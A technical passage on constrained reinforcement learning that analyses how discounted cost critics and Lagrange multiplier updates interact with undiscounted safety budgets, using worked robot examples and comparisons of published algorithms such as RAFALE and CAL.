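Li and colleagues count costs both with and without discounting. Their algorithm, RAFALE, converts the budget with the same formula, which they call "a scale calibration rather than an unbiased estimate of the remaining budget". The critic is not used to set λ. Apart from an optional extra term, λ follows the usual rule and changes in proportion to the difference between cost and budget. They measure cost as the average undiscounted total over up to ten recent episodes and multiply the difference by the conversion factor of 0.1, which affects only the size of each step. They also keep λ between zero and a fixed cap. In the navigation task, an average of 35 costs per episode against a budget of 25 raises λ by 0.004 per update. Below the cap, 250 evenly spread costs or 500 late ones would also raise λ.

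Belouadah and colleagues probably do something similar in practice. Their λ also follows the usual rule, and in the four navigation tasks their robots finished with 23.4 to 24.4 costs per episode. If the rule had used discounted costs and an unconverted limit of 25, λ would have fallen until the robots had about 250 costs per episode, so it must have followed either the true count or a converted limit.

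Updating λ from the undiscounted cost count doesn't correct the agent's individual decisions, because λ still multiplies a discounted critic. A unit cost that comes k steps after an action adds only $\lambda\gamma^k$ to the penalty for that action. This is a problem when a cost comes long after the action that caused it, as in the earlier example with delayed offers. A cost near the end of the episode isn't a problem by itself, because the agent also chooses an action just before it and faces nearly the full penalty there.

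Suppose the hospital robot has 25 chances in each episode to cut through a crowded ward and 25 chances to leave a trolley in a corridor. Cutting through gains 3 deliveries and causes a collision immediately. Leaving a trolley gains 1 delivery and causes a collision 200 steps later, still within the episode. The budget is 25 collisions, so the robot should cut through every time and never leave a trolley, for a total gain of 75 deliveries.

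With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a collision 200 steps later is only 0.134λ. For simplicity, the gains in this example are immediate and the choices don't affect one another.

| λ | Cuts through the ward? | Leaves the trolley? | Collisions | Deliveries gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Yes | Yes | 50 | 100 |
| Between 3 and 7.46 | No | Yes | 25 | 25 |
| Above 7.46 | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Training raises λ until it passes 3, when the collision count drops to 25 and λ stops rising. The robot then meets its limit exactly, so a designer who looked only at the collision count wouldn't notice that it gains only a third of the deliveries it could. No value of λ produces the right choice, because raising λ raises both charges in the same proportion. With an undiscounted cost critic, any λ between 1 and 3 would make the robot cut through and never leave a trolley.

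The true count of costs therefore enforces the limit on average, while the discounted critic determines which costs the policy incurs within it. Taken literally, the problem that Li and colleagues state also has unequal discount factors, which make the exchange rate between reward and cost change over time, but their algorithm uses the same λ at every step of the episode.

### When the penalty has a threshold

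At a fixed λ, the limit in an ordinary Lagrangian doesn't affect the choice of action. RAFALE replaces the linear penalty with one that starts only when the predicted discounted cost exceeds a threshold:

$$\tau=h-\frac{\lambda}{\rho}.$$

Here h is the converted limit, and ρ = 0.1 sets the strength of the penalty. Above the threshold, the marginal penalty on discounted cost is ρ times the excess. The conversion now affects every decision.

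In the navigation task, where h = 2.5, the threshold is 1.5 when λ is 0.1. An action that leads to four immediate costs has a predicted cost of 4 and an effective price of 0.25. If the same four costs come 100 steps later, their discounted total is 1.46, which is below the threshold, so the penalty is zero. Once λ reaches 0.25, the threshold is zero or lower, so the agent is penalized for every predicted cost, though less for later ones.

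Li and colleagues warn that ranking actions by discounted cost doesn't by itself ensure that a policy meets the undiscounted budget.

Mixed units can also distort a single policy update. Belouadah and colleagues estimate a new policy's cost as the old policy's cost plus a predicted change, and apply an extra correction while the estimate exceeds the limit. The predicted change comes from discounted cost estimates. Suppose the old policy has 35 evenly spread costs and the limit is 25. If a programmer enters the true count of 35 as the old policy's cost, the predicted change must be −10 to reach the limit. But the discounted total of those 35 costs is only 3.5, so even a policy with no costs would have an estimated cost of 31.5, and the correction would stay on throughout the update.

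### What the experiments can tell us

RAFALE's final average cost was within the budget on all seven tasks, at 0.3 to 5.4 on the six locomotion tasks and 20.7 on the navigation task. Li and colleagues also ran an earlier algorithm, CAL, with a converted limit for both its critic and its multiplier. CAL exceeded the budget on four tasks, in the worst case averaging a cost of 16.6 against a budget of 10. This fits the idea that it is better to set λ using true counts, but CAL also differs from RAFALE in its penalty and in how it represents its policy.

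In more relevant tests, Li and colleagues changed parts of RAFALE but kept its update for λ. They tried two other penalties and two other types of policy on three locomotion tasks. Every version, including the one with an ordinary linear penalty, finished with an average cost within the budget, although some individual runs exceeded it. Updating λ from true counts therefore seems to work without the rest of RAFALE.

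However, the multiplier λ reacts slowly. Li and colleagues keep it at zero for the first 200,000 steps, and afterwards it responds only to finished episodes. During training, RAFALE's average cost peaked at 126 on one locomotion task and 82 on another, against a budget of 10.

None of these comparisons varies the cost discount, which is 0.99 for both RAFALE and CAL. The locomotion tasks would also be a weak test of it, because they penalise excessive speed, and a robot usually exceeds a speed limit soon after the action that causes it. A better test would be to train one algorithm with several cost discounts on a task with long delays between actions and their costs, such as the trolley task, and compare rewards at the same true count.

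### Choosing a higher discount factor for costs

We can at least calculate the effect of a higher discount factor. The third column below shows how many costs the converted limit allows if they are spread evenly over the second half of the episode and the algorithm reads the critic only at the episode's start.

| Cost discount factor | Converted limit | Costs allowed in the second half | Weight of a cost 200 steps later |
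|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5 | All 500 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 33 | 0.82 |
| 0.9999 | 23.8 | 25.6 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

At a discount factor of 0.999, most of the error is gone. The robot with the trolley would also choose correctly, since that example only requires a factor above about 0.9945.

A higher discount factor makes the critic's task harder, because it must predict costs further ahead. It also weakens the bound that Achiam and colleagues prove for a single update, which contains the term $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes this term about 100 times larger. Their method applies γ to reward as well, while Ma and colleagues define a separate discount factor for cost, although they set both to 0.99.

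The converted limit must also cover the same time span as the critic's predictions. RAFALE's critic treats the end of an episode as an interruption and includes the costs expected after it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this barely changes the prediction at the start of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a policy with exactly 25 costs per 1,000 steps has a predicted discounted cost of 25, well above the converted limit of 15.8. For such a critic, the limit should be the cost rate divided by $1-\gamma$, without the factor $1-\gamma^N$.

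A critic for the long-run average cost would use no discount. It would estimate the bias of the cost, so a collision 200 steps after its cause would count in full.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, train a language model without a cost critic. The model handles customer complaints about food deliveries and must limit expensive decisions such as compensation. The formal constraint is discounted, but the algorithm adjusts λ according to the current average cost. It subtracts λ from the score of each turn in which the model makes an expensive decision, so the penalty for compensation is the same at turn 10 as at turn 1.

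This works well if each cost comes directly from one decision. But if a careless reply at turn 2 makes the customer demand compensation at turn 6, only turn 6 gets the penalty. For the reply at turn 2, this has the same effect as a cost discount factor of zero.
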